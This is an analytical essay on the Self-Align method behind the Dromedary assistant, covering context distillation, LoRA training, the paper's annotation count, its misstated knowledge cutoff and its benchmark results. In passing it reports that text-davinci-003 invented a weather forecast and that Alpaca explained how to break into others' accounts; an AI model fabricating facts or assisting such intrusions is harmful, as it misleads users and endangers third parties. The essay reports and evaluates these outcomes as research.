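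In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues first tried to make a base model helpful, honest and harmless with a prompt alone. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. None of the conversations included a refusal, yet the prompt improved the models' scores on questions about harm. This is consistent with LLaMA's refusals under the Watson prompt, which also contained no example of a refusal. But Askell and Bai's prompt took up space in the context window and wasted computation.

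Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt doesn't have the same effect as giving it the prompt, as Askell and colleagues showed with a toy example. Given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, a language model continues with 64. After fine-tuning on the same sequence, it is very good at counting, but it doesn't expect a new text to start with 64. Training on a text makes similar texts more likely, so fine-tuning LLaMA on Sun and colleagues' prompt would have made it more likely to write lists of rules for an assistant called Watson, but not necessarily to follow them.

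Context distillation instead trains a model to imitate its own prompted behavior. If p₀ is the original model, C the prompt, X a text and p the model in training, the aim is to minimise

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they match. Suppose the prompted model gives the next token an 80% chance of being "I" and a 20% chance of being "Sure", while the unprompted model gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this divergence at every position in a large body of text.

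Askell and colleagues put the prompt before each passage and ran their largest model over a mixture of ordinary training text and text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each position they stored the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, then trained models to match those probabilities without the prompt. On many tests these distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which they treat as weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

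Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general recipe. The developer chooses a source of queries, a detailed prompt for the teacher, a shorter prompt for the student, and a rule for extracting the final answer from whatever the teacher writes. Teacher and student begin as the same model, so the student has nothing to learn except what the longer prompt adds. On ten language tasks, a student without instructions scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it, against 43.4 for the teacher with instructions. (These are ROUGE-L scores.)

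A developer with a handful of good examples could skip the teacher and train on the examples directly. Snell and colleagues compared this approach with distillation on turning English questions into database queries. With four examples per database, direct training got 13.4% right and distillation got 22.1%. With eight, the figures were 18.9% and 27.9%. This supports Sun and colleagues' decision to have LLaMA generate a quarter of a million responses modeled on the five exemplars before any training, since five conversations would have made a very small training set.

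### Principle engraving

Sun and colleagues use the term "context distillation" for their fourth stage, verbose cloning, but the third stage fits the definition just as well. Let P stand for the principles, E for the exemplars and q for a query. The base model, p₀, produces a thought t and a response r:

(t, r) ~ p₀( · | P, E, q )

The symbol ~ means that the text on the left is a random sample from the probabilities on the right. The researchers then drop P, E and t. They fine-tune a copy of LLaMA, p₁, to minimise the following sum over all the pairs they kept, where I is a short introduction:

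L₁ = −Σ log p₁( r | I, q )

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The loss is the negative of this sum. A token that the model gives a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gives a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss and therefore raises the probability of the words that LLaMA wrote when it had the long prompt.

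Minimising this formula has nearly the same effect as minimising the KL divergence between teacher and student. When the responses are random samples from the teacher, the average of −log p₁(r) equals the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both. In practice the match is approximate, because Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and discarded the low-quality answers. Their student therefore learned from a sharpened and partly cleaned-up version of its teacher. Snell and colleagues avoided training on single samples because each one loses the probabilities of the tokens that weren't chosen, which wastes information and makes training noisier. However, sampled answers are ordinary text, which researchers can filter, read and publish.

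Dropping the thoughts corresponds to Snell and colleagues' extraction rule. The student must give the teacher's answer without writing out the intermediate text that the teacher used to reach it. Snell and colleagues trained a small model to do sums of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, then distilled only its answers. The student's accuracy without any steps rose from 0% to 95%, slightly above the teacher's 93%. With a larger, general-purpose model, however, the same kind of training raised direct accuracy on eight-digit sums only from 1% to 17%. Self-Align's thoughts contain no such working, so its student had less to learn to do without writing it out. Sun and colleagues could also have kept the thoughts in the training data.

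Some of the principles' content stayed in the prompt. The introduction gives the assistant's name, describes it as helpful, ethical and reliable (the adjectives that begin every thought), and states that its training data ends in September 2021, which covers most of principle 12. The researchers also replaced "Watson" with "Dromedary" in the answers and added 910 question-and-answer pairs adapted from the Vicuna project so that the model would identify itself correctly.

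"Engraving" is a slightly misleading name for this process. The student is trained only on questions and answers, without the sixteen principles, so a principle can affect the student only where it changed LLaMA's answers. If LLaMA cited a principle in its thoughts but didn't follow it, training on that answer won't help the student follow the principle and may make it less likely to.

Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a student can learn the wrong cue. They assigned numbers to four classification tasks and trained a student to do whichever task matched the number in its prompt. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number had appeared only with its own task's texts, the student still scored 61% on a task under the wrong number, because it relied on the text and largely ignored the number. Mixing the texts during training reduced this to 16%. In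 Self-Align the introduction hardly varies, so the query is the only useful cue to the kind of answer needed. The student could learn to say it has no live data whenever a question mentions the weather, without learning the general principle that a static model has no real-time information.

### Training 0.13% of the model

Fine-tuning all of LLaMA-65B would have required a great deal of memory, so the researchers used LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input a, the output becomes

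h = Wa + BAa

The correction BA has the same dimensions as W but far fewer independent entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights per matrix as the rank (the width of the thin matrices) times the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. In full fine-tuning, it would be the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

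*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it can reduce the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. On the models tested, it performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. Much of the memory saving comes from adjusting fewer weights, because the training algorithm keeps two running averages for each weight it adjusts.

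The Dromedary team's model card gives an adapter rank of 16 and lists four matrices per layer, all in the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The 65-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a dimension of 8,192 (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*), so each matrix has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, weights. The adapter for one matrix has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights. With four matrices in each of 80 layers, the adapters have about 84 million trainable weights in total, or 0.13% of the model's 65.2 billion.

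Both rounds of training were short. In the first, the researchers updated the adapter after every 768 pairs and went through the data once, which took about 335 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to its peak of 0.0004 over the first 100 steps and then fell steadily to zero. The second round used the same settings on a larger dataset and took about 465 steps. With a limit of 768 tokens per example, that round used at most about 276 million tokens, or 0.02% of the 1.4 trillion on which Meta trained LLaMA. Such brief training is consistent with the idea that LLaMA already had most of the abilities a good assistant needs, but it doesn't prove it, because the adapter's 84 million weights can still store a lot of information.

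### Did the engraved model beat the prompted one?

Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model "surpasses its prompted counterpart on alignment benchmarks". They attribute this to a generalization effect, which they think occurs when training optimises a model directly for helpful, ethical and reliable output. If they are right, engraving both saves space and improves on the answers the model was trained to copy.

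Earlier experiments on context distillation give some reason to doubt that a student can outperform its teacher. Snell and colleagues say the teacher's performance is generally an upper bound on the student's, with their addition model as a narrow exception. Askell and colleagues' contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one. But Self-Align's student had two advantages over its teacher. It trained only on the 71% of answers that remained after filtering removed the worst ones, and it had most of its context window free.

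The published scores are inconclusive. The most relevant ones come from HHH Eval, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness written by Askell and colleagues. It has about 200 questions, and the model must pick the better of two answers to each. LLaMA was right 77% of the time and the engraved model 85%. Most of the gain came from the roughly fifty questions about harm, where the score rose from 71% to 91%.

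In this test, Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA the same prompt as Dromedary, a self-introduction of about 200 words that restates only a few of the principles. They report no score for LLaMA with the full prompt of sixteen principles and five exemplars, which it had used to produce the training data. The results are good evidence that engraving the principles beats a short prompt, but it is still unknown whether Dromedary outperforms LLaMA with the full prompt. The researchers could have checked this with little extra work by having both models answer a few hundred new questions, short enough to fit alongside the full prompt, and asking people to compare the answers.

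### Why the answers needed a second round

Sun and colleagues found that the engraved model's answers were often too brief and that it sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question. Both faults were already in the training data, probably because of the crowded context window, the short exemplars and principle 8 (knowledge recitation). Distillation passes on the teacher's faults as well as its strengths because the loss rewards any match with the teacher's text.

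Engraving the principles into the weights had freed space in the context window, so the researchers could use a new prompt of about 350 words, allow answers of up to 512 tokens (twice the earlier cap), and still have roughly 1,000 tokens left for the query.

The new prompt describes the assistant as "Dromedary (extensive)", a model that specialises in long and detailed responses. These responses should have "longer, well-organized paragraphs" and a comprehensive analysis that may include historical context, scientific principles, various perspectives or future developments. This addresses the brevity but is unlikely to fix the recitation, because a model that already drifts into encyclopedia passages is now instructed to add background. The only parts of the prompt that might limit this are a phrase about discerning the user's intent and another about answering the immediate query.

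In the rest of the prompt, the assistant introduces itself and restates some of the principles. It describes its responses as positive, interesting, helpful and engaging (principle 3) and its reasoning as rigorous, intelligent and defensible (principle 5). It also promises to put user safety first (principle 1) and to cover several aspects of a topic in depth (principle 6).

The self-introduction also describes how to refuse, which none of the five exemplars had shown. When asked a harmful question, the assistant should redirect the user, emphasise the negative consequences and explain its reasons. The final model's refusals look very much like this. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it declined and gave seven numbered points, mostly about how stealing harms the thief, the shop and the community. When LLaMA refused to discuss narcotics in the second stage, the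 only reason it gave was that the assistant is ethical. The final model normally had a version of this self-introduction in its prompt during testing, so its style of refusal may come partly from the prompt and partly from training.

### Starting again from LLaMA

With V for the new prompt, the engraved model p₁ writes a longer response r′ to each query:

r′ ~ p₁( · | V, q )

The researchers then train the final model, p₂, to minimise

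L₂ = −Σ log p₂( r′ | S, q )

Here S is a standard two-sentence prompt that names the assistant, again describes it as helpful, ethical and reliable, and gives the date of its training data. Some training examples used the longer introduction from the first round instead. The final model starts from the original LLaMA weights, not those of the engraved model.

| | Principle engraving | Verbose cloning |
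|---|---|---|
| Teacher | LLaMA-65B | Engraved model |
| Teacher's prompt | Sixteen principles, five exemplars | Request for detail, self-introduction |
| Text removed before training | Principles, exemplars, thoughts | Request for detail |
| Starting weights of the student | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-65B |
| Training pairs | 258,878, plus 910 borrowed | 358,777 |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
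| Temperature and top-p | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Longest training example | 512 tokens | 768 tokens |
| Training steps | About 335 | About 465 |

Verbose cloning differs from textbook context distillation because the teacher and student don't start as the same model. The final model therefore has to learn both how the engraved model behaves and what the request for detail adds. Learning the first is ordinary distillation from one model to another. This doesn't undermine the claim to have worked from scratch, because the teacher was trained on LLaMA's own answers. But the final model's training data includes none of the answers written under the sixteen principles, so anything the engraved model failed to learn from them is lost. The principles reach the final model only through the engraved model's longer answers and the self-introduction, which restates a few of them.

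Sun and colleagues do not explain why they started the second round from a new copy of LLaMA. They could have continued training the engraved model, as in the sequential version of context distillation that Snell and colleagues describe, where the student keeps its weights from one round to the next. Sun and colleagues may have started over because the engraved model had learned to stop early and would have had to unlearn this.

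The second round also recovered many queries that the first had discarded. After the second stage, the researchers had dropped 107,840 of the 366,718 prompts because LLaMA answered them poorly, even with all sixteen principles in its prompt. The final training set used the engraved model's answers to 358,777 queries, 98% of the original total. If these are all different queries from the same pool, at least 99,899 of them, more than a quarter of the final training set, had failed the filter the first time.

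The engraved model may have handled these questions better. It had more room in its context window, and some of the earlier failures may have come from long queries that nearly filled the window. The researchers also sampled its answers more strictly and penalized repeated words, which made long answers less likely to loop. But it had never trained on answers to these questions, and it wrote no thoughts naming the principles that applied. Sun and colleagues don't explain why so few answers were lost in this round, and they report no comparison of the two sets of answers.

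HHH Eval gives some indication of how much survived the transfer. The engraved model and the final model both picked the better answer to 91% of the questions about harm and 74% of those about honesty, so the fresh start caused no measurable loss in these two categories. LLaMA scored only 71% and 72%, even though all three models had the self-introduction in their prompts. Over the whole test, the final model scored 83%, two points below the engraved model. This drop is a small example of what Sun and colleagues call the verbose tax.

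## Did it really take fewer than 300 lines of human annotation?

The claim of fewer than 300 lines is roughly true as a literal count. People wrote between 216 and about 300 lines of text for training Dromedary, depending on which texts are counted, though the total is higher if it includes 910 short question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project. The claim's two implications, that very little human information went into the model and that no existing assistant contributed to it, are only partly true.

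Sun and colleagues give the figure of fewer than 300 lines in their abstract, and IBM Research repeats it word for word on its project page. On the model card, the Dromedary team lists these lines as the whole training dataset, although the final model was trained on 358,777 machine-written answers.

### Counting the lines

The abstract's count covers the seed prompts, the principles and the exemplars.

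| Text | Items | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks from Self-Instruct | 175 | 175 |
| Seed questions for the twenty question types | 20 | 20 |
| Principles | 16 | 16 |
| Exemplars | 5 | 41 |
| Total | 216 | 252 |

In the last column, each paragraph, list item and line of code counts as one line, and blank lines don't count. An exemplar is a whole conversation, so it has several lines. The one about sorting a list has 14, including the program. A Self-Instruct seed counts as one line because Self-Instruct stored each task on a single line of a data file, however long the task was.

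Most of these lines are other people's work. The Self-Instruct researchers and their labmates wrote 175 of the 216 items, or 81%, before Self-Align existed, and Microsoft had written most of the wording of four of the remaining 41. Sun and colleagues deserve some credit for counting the 175 borrowed seeds, since they could have described them as an existing dataset and advertised a smaller number.

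### Comparing lines with records

Sun and colleagues compare Dromedary with ten other assistants in a table of "total annotations". They enter a question mark for four of them (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4). Their figures for five of the other six are below, with a description of what each counts. OpenAssistant was an open project that collected its own conversations from annotators, and Dolly-V2 is a model from the software company Databricks.

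| System | Total | What one unit is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 77,000 | A query, with or without human labels | Users and contractors |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | An instruction and a response | text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna | 70,000 | A conversation | Users and ChatGPT |
| OpenAssistant | 161,000 | A message in a conversation | Annotators |
| Dolly-V2 | 15,000 | A query and a response | Databricks employees |
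| Dromedary | Fewer than 300 | A line of text | The researchers and others |

The comparison is between lines of text and several kinds of records. InstructGPT's 77,000 appears to be the sum of the queries in OpenAI's three stages of training: 13,000 with written answers, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 with no new labels. Without the unlabeled queries, the total is 46,000, slightly below the "at least 50K" annotations that Sun and colleagues attribute to InstructGPT and Alpaca. Each of the 33,000 rankings covers several answers, though, so counting queries understates the contractors' work. Dolly-V2, at 15,000, is well below 50,000 and had no aligned teacher either.

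Sun and colleagues also write that their method reduces human supervision "by several orders of magnitude". If we count 216 items for Dromedary, InstructGPT used about 350 times as many and Dolly-V2 about 70 times as many. The first ratio is between two and three orders of magnitude and the second is just under two, so "several" is generous.

Alpaca's figure is the most misleading, because text-davinci-003 wrote those 52,000 responses. Alpaca's developers started from the same 175 seeds as Sun and colleagues and needed no principles or exemplars, so Alpaca required fewer human-written lines than Dromedary. Dromedary trained on far more machine-written answers than Alpaca did, but Sun and colleagues leave these out of the total because they came from LLaMA and a model trained on LLaMA's answers. The main difference between the two systems is which models generated their training answers, and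 a single column of totals obscures this.

The table also omits Dromedary's closest predecessor, the GPT-3 model that the Self-Instruct researchers trained on its own output. That model started from 175 human-written tasks and had no aligned teacher, so it used less human annotation than Dromedary, which is the measure Sun and colleagues advertise. They have a reasonable answer, because a footnote in their paper cites Self-Instruct as an example of following simple instructions, not of alignment. By that standard, Self-Align's achievement would be what it added with 41 more items, such as refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance, which is a more modest but more interesting claim about annotation than the table suggests.

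### What the count leaves out

Each of the 175 Self-Instruct seeds includes a human-written answer, although the abstract calls them only "seed prompts". This omission hardly matters, because LLaMA wrote new answers to all the training questions. The seed answers could at most have influenced the kinds of questions it produced.

The 910 pairs from Vicuna are the largest omission by number, more than four times the 216 items. Unlike the seeds, they also went straight into the engraved model's training data. The Vicuna file consists of brief exchanges in which a user asks questions such as "Who are you?" or "What's your name?", and each question recurs with several nearly identical answers. In other exchanges, the user asks whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta created the assistant, and the answer is always no. Sun and colleagues used a modified version, presumably with Dromedary's name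 and developers in place of Vicuna's.

These pairs make the claim of "fewer than 300 lines" false if it covers all the training text from outside LLaMA. They matter much less for the model's behavior. Their underlying questions and answer templates could fit in under a hundred lines, and the pairs make up only 0.35% of the engraved model's training data. They taught the model what to call itself, and probably almost nothing about being helpful or refusing a request.

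The team seems not to have regarded them as annotation, and calls them "dummy data" in the paper. According to the project's front page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, all the human annotations are in the folder of prompts. But in *Training Experiences*, the project's guide to its training code, the Vicuna file for Dromedary-2 is in a separate folder, and a script merges it with the model's own answers.

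For one benchmark, the researchers also put two example conversations in Dromedary's prompt, one of them from the Vicuna project. Dromedary did not train on these examples, so they affect how to interpret that benchmark score more than they affect the annotation count.

The prompts for the other stages are few but important. The self-introduction for principle engraving has 8 lines, the prompt for longer answers has 11, and the two prompts for generating topics and questions have 17 between them, partly in Alpaca's wording. These prompts, plus five lines of headings and introductory text around the principles and exemplars, bring the total from 252 to 293 lines. A further prompt, for the ordinary Self-Instruct questions, would probably bring it to 300 or slightly more.

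The literal claim is therefore more or less true, but the abstract's list gives a poor idea of which human-written lines had the most influence. The 11-line prompt for longer answers, which also describes how to refuse a harmful request, affected every answer the final model was trained on. If the count is meant to show how much human guidance shaped Dromedary, this prompt belongs in it more than any seed question does.

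Of the work the line count omits, revising the prompts is the hardest to measure. Sun and colleagues added verbose cloning only after testing the engraved model, and they decided what counted as a low-quality answer. They do not report how many drafts of the principles and exemplars they tried, or how many answers they read. A researcher who read 200 answers and then rewrote one sentence of a prompt would have judged 200 answers without adding to the line count.

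The count leaves out the work of revising prompts and instructions, which is probably the most important omission for anyone who wants to know how much work the method takes. It matters less when comparing the method with other systems, because their developers also did this work without counting it. A team repeating the recipe could skip most of it by using the published prompts, but a team writing principles for a different purpose would have to do its own.

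### How much human information went in?

Counting lines is also a poor way to measure information. When a labeller picks the better of two answers, the choice conveys at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. English text conveys very roughly one bit per letter, since readers can guess much of it from what came before. The first principle has 135 letters, so it contains about as much information as 135 such choices. All sixteen principles together would contain as much as one to two thousand choices.

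Self-Align still used much less human information than InstructGPT did. If OpenAI's contractors wrote only twenty words for each of the 13,000 queries they answered, they wrote more than a million letters. The whole Watson prompt, including its principles and exemplars, has about 6,000 letters. Even with the 175 seed tasks added, the total would be a small fraction of InstructGPT's. These are crude estimates, and a bit of information about spelling is worth less than a bit about when to refuse. But they suggest that the reduction is real and doesn't depend on counting long sentences as single lines.

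The figure of fewer than 300 lines, however, covers only the training after the base model. Touvron and colleagues report that Stack Exchange supplied 2% of LLaMA's training data, which comes to about 28 billion tokens. They sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, based on users' votes. LLaMA therefore trained on a huge number of questions, each followed first by the answer that users had rated highest. This is close to the data that developers use for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the order of the answers already reflects human preferences.

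Meta also used human judgement to choose web pages for LLaMA's training data. Its researchers trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia's editors cite as references from random pages, and discarded pages it did not classify as references.

None of this counts against Self-Align in a comparison with other assistants, since their base models also trained on vast amounts of human writing. But it means the paper's phrase "virtually annotation-free" can describe only the step from LLaMA to Dromedary. It is fair to say that this step used little human information, but not that Dromedary as a whole did.

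### ChatGPT's manner without ChatGPT's answers

No existing assistant wrote the answers in Dromedary's main training set, so in this respect the contrast with Alpaca and Vicuna is real.

LLaMA itself was probably almost free of ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the dates that Touvron and colleagues give for LLaMA's data are all earlier. The main collection of web pages dates from 2017 to 2020, and the Wikipedia data from June to August 2022. Developers who start from a more recent base model can't assume the same, because people have since posted so much assistant-written text online.

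Dromedary nevertheless sounds like ChatGPT, and so do the exemplars, which use the phrase "As an AI language model" and give a September 2021 cutoff. Sun and colleagues print a very similar answer from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. When asked about the weather in New York, Vicuna replied that "as an AI language model" it had no real-time information and that its data went up to 2021. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, made up a forecast.

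The September 2021 cutoff is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the phrase "As an AI language model", which anyone writing lines for an AI assistant might come up with. OpenAI gave that cutoff for ChatGPT, and it doesn't match LLaMA's data. The main web collection, 67% of the training mix, stops in 2020, and the Wikipedia articles run until the summer of 2022, almost a year after the supposed cutoff.

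Most likely, the researchers knew ChatGPT well, as most people in the field did by the spring of 2023, and wrote the exemplars in its style, including the year 2021. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues don't explain where the exemplars' wording came from. The year could also have come from Microsoft's rules for Bing, from which they borrowed other wording. Their prompt for longer answers, which describes a model able to "delve deep into complex topics", reads like ChatGPT too, but they describe it as human-crafted, and its style alone is weak evidence of who drafted it.

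The wrong date could have made the assistant less useful. LLaMA's Wikipedia data probably included the results of the February 2022 Winter Olympics. But if a user asked who had won an event there, the expected response under principle 12 (dated knowledge) and the president exemplar would be that the assistant's knowledge ends in September 2021. The researchers were training the model to be candid about its limits, but they misstated those limits. The Dromedary team repeats the date on the model card as a fact about the model.

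Sun and colleagues' claim that they used no aligned teacher therefore holds for Dromedary's answers, but its persona probably came from ChatGPT through the people who wrote the prompt. This dependence is much weaker than Alpaca's. Five conversations in ChatGPT's style can show a model how to phrase a disclaimer or lay out a list, but they can't transfer ChatGPT's information about chemistry or contract law. Alpaca's 52,000 responses could transfer some such information from its own teacher model, as well as style.

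The method also doesn't seem to require an existing assistant to imitate. In 2021, about a year before ChatGPT existed, Askell and colleagues steered a base model with conversations they wrote themselves. Developers with no access to an assistant could write similar exemplars. They would have to decide for themselves how the assistant should sound, which Sun and colleagues apparently did not do.

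The wrong cutoff date is also relevant to the researchers' argument that people can inspect a short list of principles. The front page copied by Ecosyste.ms lists no download for the answers LLaMA wrote under the sixteen principles, but the prompts are public and short. Anyone who compares them with the LLaMA paper can find the wrong date in a few minutes. A similar mistake spread across 33,000 rankings by contractors would be much harder to find. The researchers could have found the wrong date just as easily, but it remained in the revised paper they posted in December 2023.

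## Did Dromedary outperform Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca?

Dromedary probably outperformed Alpaca, mainly in avoiding false statements and recognising harmful answers. The evidence that it outperformed text-davinci-003 is weaker. On one benchmark it made fewer false statements than text-davinci-003, but it gave only slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The only other evidence is GPT-4's assessment of the two models' answers to 80 questions.

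Sun and colleagues write that Dromedary "significantly surpasses" both models. They used TruthfulQA, which has multiple-choice and written parts; HHH Eval, which measures helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness; and the 80 questions LMSYS had used to compare Vicuna with ChatGPT. Their tables give no margins of error, so "significantly" doesn't have its statistical meaning here, but the scores and the number of questions are enough for a rough check.

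### How large a gap could be luck?

Suppose a model gets a share p of n questions right. A different set of n similar questions would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By convention, researchers don't treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as strong evidence that the models differ.

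With 817 questions and scores near 60%, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 2.4 percentage points, so a five-point lead is probably real. With 50 questions, the standard error can be seven points or more. These figures assume that the two models answered separate sets of questions. Here they answered the same ones, which usually makes the standard error somewhat smaller, so a gap just under the threshold may still be real.

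### TruthfulQA: choosing the true answer

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often language models repeat falsehoods common in human writing. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*. In the multiple-choice part, the model must pick the true answer from usually two to seven options.

The usual way to score this is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the wording of each option. But a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the myth that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years than to the correct answer, even if it has also learned the correct answer.

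Sun and colleagues instead gave Dromedary one option at a time, in a prompt where a user sitting an exam asks whether the answer is true or false. The prompt also supplies the start of Dromedary's reply, "Sure! The given answer is". They ranked the options by how likely the model was to continue with "true" or "false".

Dromedary chose the correct answer 69% of the time, well above GPT-4. Sun and colleagues call this a new state of the art. The score is probably from the engraved model, since they also report that verbose cloning lowered scores on multiple-choice tests.

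The true-or-false method is sensible, and arguably closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure. However, Sun and colleagues didn't use it on GPT-4, because they copied that model's score from OpenAI's report. Dromedary's lead could therefore come from its training, the evaluation method, or both. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a similar problem with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which the same LLaMA models got different scores depending on how evaluators ran it.

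TruthfulQA's creators issued a version with two options per question in 2025, after other researchers had shown that patterns in the original multiple-choice options could reveal the right answer. Dromedary's 69% was a respectable score for an open model in 2023, but it is weak evidence that the model was more truthful than GPT-4.

### TruthfulQA: writing a true answer

In the written part, the model answers each question in its own words. Sun and colleagues used specially trained models, run through OpenAI's service, to judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

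The last column of this table is the difference between the two before it.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 28% | 25% | 3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 57% | 53% | 4% |
| Alpaca-65B | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 59% | 1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| Dromedary (non-verbose) | 74% | 57% | 17% |
| Dromedary (final) | 72% | 61% | 11% |

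The final Dromedary gave truthful answers 12 percentage points more often than text-davinci-003, a gap of about five standard errors. But ten of those points came from truthful answers that contained no useful information. Dromedary's lead in answers that were both truthful and informative was only two points, less than one standard error.

That lead is still unlikely to be statistically significant after accounting for both models having answered the same questions. Two points is about 16 answers. A net gain of 16 would exceed two standard errors only if the models got different results on no more than about 67 of the 817 questions, which is very unlikely for models trained so differently.

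The 12-point difference still has some value, because a false answer can do more damage than an empty one, and text-davinci-003 gave about 327 false answers to Dromedary's 229. One would also expect this result from a method whose prompt has so much about admitting ignorance. It is evidence that Dromedary made fewer false statements than text-davinci-003, but not that it answered more questions well.

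The result against Alpaca is much clearer. Dromedary led by 25 points on truthfulness and by 14 on answers that were both truthful and informative, and even the 14-point lead is more than five standard errors. Dromedary also beat its base model, LLaMA, by eight points on the combined measure, or about three standard errors. That comparison is less secure because Sun and colleagues took LLaMA's score from Touvron and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning the test with their own prompt.

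Vicuna did far better than Dromedary with a fifth of the parameters. It was truthful and informative 84% of the time, compared with 41% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA it was built on. For getting truthful answers out of LLaMA, training on ChatGPT conversations worked much better than Self-Align. But distillation doesn't always help. Alpaca-65B scored below both its teacher, text-davinci-003, and plain LLaMA-65B.

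### HHH Eval: recognising the better answer

HHH Eval has about 50 comparisons in each of four categories. The model sees a question with two answers, labelled A and B, and the user again claims to be in an exam and asks which is right. In the original data the correct answer is always A, so a model that always chose A would get full marks. Sun and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and combined the scores.

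| Category | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | ChatGPT | Dromedary (non-verbose) | Dromedary (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 71% | 76% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Helpful | 83% | 85% | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| Honest | 72% | 72% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Other | 84% | 86% | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| Overall | 77% | 79% | 87% | 85% | 83% |

The final Dromedary scored four points higher than Alpaca overall, a gap of about eight answers, or one standard error. It scored four points lower than ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues describe its improvement over LLaMA and Alpaca as significant and its shortfall against ChatGPT as marginal, but the overall scores are no stronger evidence that it beats Alpaca than that it trails ChatGPT.

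The harmlessness score is more informative. Dromedary got 91% to Alpaca's 76%, a difference of seven or eight answers and about two standard errors. Dromedary's whole lead over Alpaca comes from this category. Of the other three, it tied in one, was one answer ahead in another and was two or three behind in the third. Although one category out of four can stand out by chance, that is less of a concern here because the early stages were meant to improve harmlessness, and Dromedary's lead over LLaMA in this category is even larger, at 20 points.

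Dromedary's prompt included a promise to redirect harmful requests. This may have contributed to its lead over Alpaca, since Sun and colleagues don't specify which prompt Alpaca had. LLaMA had the same prompt as Dromedary, so the prompt can't explain Dromedary's gain over LLaMA.

Picking the less harmful of two finished answers is easier than writing a harmless one, but a few written examples in the Self-Align paper's appendix agree with the scores. When users asked how to get into someone else's online accounts or how to join a white supremacist group, Alpaca explained how, while Dromedary and text-davinci-003 refused. Sun and colleagues report no HHH Eval score for text-davinci-003, so they have no benchmark evidence that Dromedary was less harmful than that model.

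The paper does include two results from Anthropic. A model made by context distillation got 77% overall, and a preference model (also called a reward model) got 86%. The non-verbose Dromedary came very close to the preference model with 85%, even though Anthropic had trained that model on people's choices between answers, and choosing between answers is exactly what HHH Eval tests. The two systems had different base models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is one of the more impressive results in the paper.

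### Was there a verbose tax?

Sun and colleagues found that verbose cloning improved the model's written answers but worsened its performance on several multiple-choice tests. They called this loss a "verbose tax", adapting the term "alignment tax", which Anthropic researchers had used for the abilities a model loses when developers train it to behave well.

HHH Eval provides very little evidence for this tax. The overall drop of two points is about four answers in 200, or roughly half a standard error. The evidence would be strongest if the two models differed on exactly four questions and the final model got all four wrong, but even then, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Nearly all of the loss is in the "other" category.

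Sun and colleagues write that the loss was greatest "in ranking more trustworthy responses". They must mean the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, since the honesty score on HHH Eval stayed the same. A loss there deserves more attention because the test has 817 questions, so a drop of about five points would exceed two standard errors.

In the written part of TruthfulQA, verbose cloning seems to have made answers slightly less truthful but more informative. The share of truthful answers fell from 74% to 72%, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%. Neither change reaches two standard errors, but both are consistent with a model that says more, which will sometimes say something false where it would previously have said nothing, and will more often say something useful.

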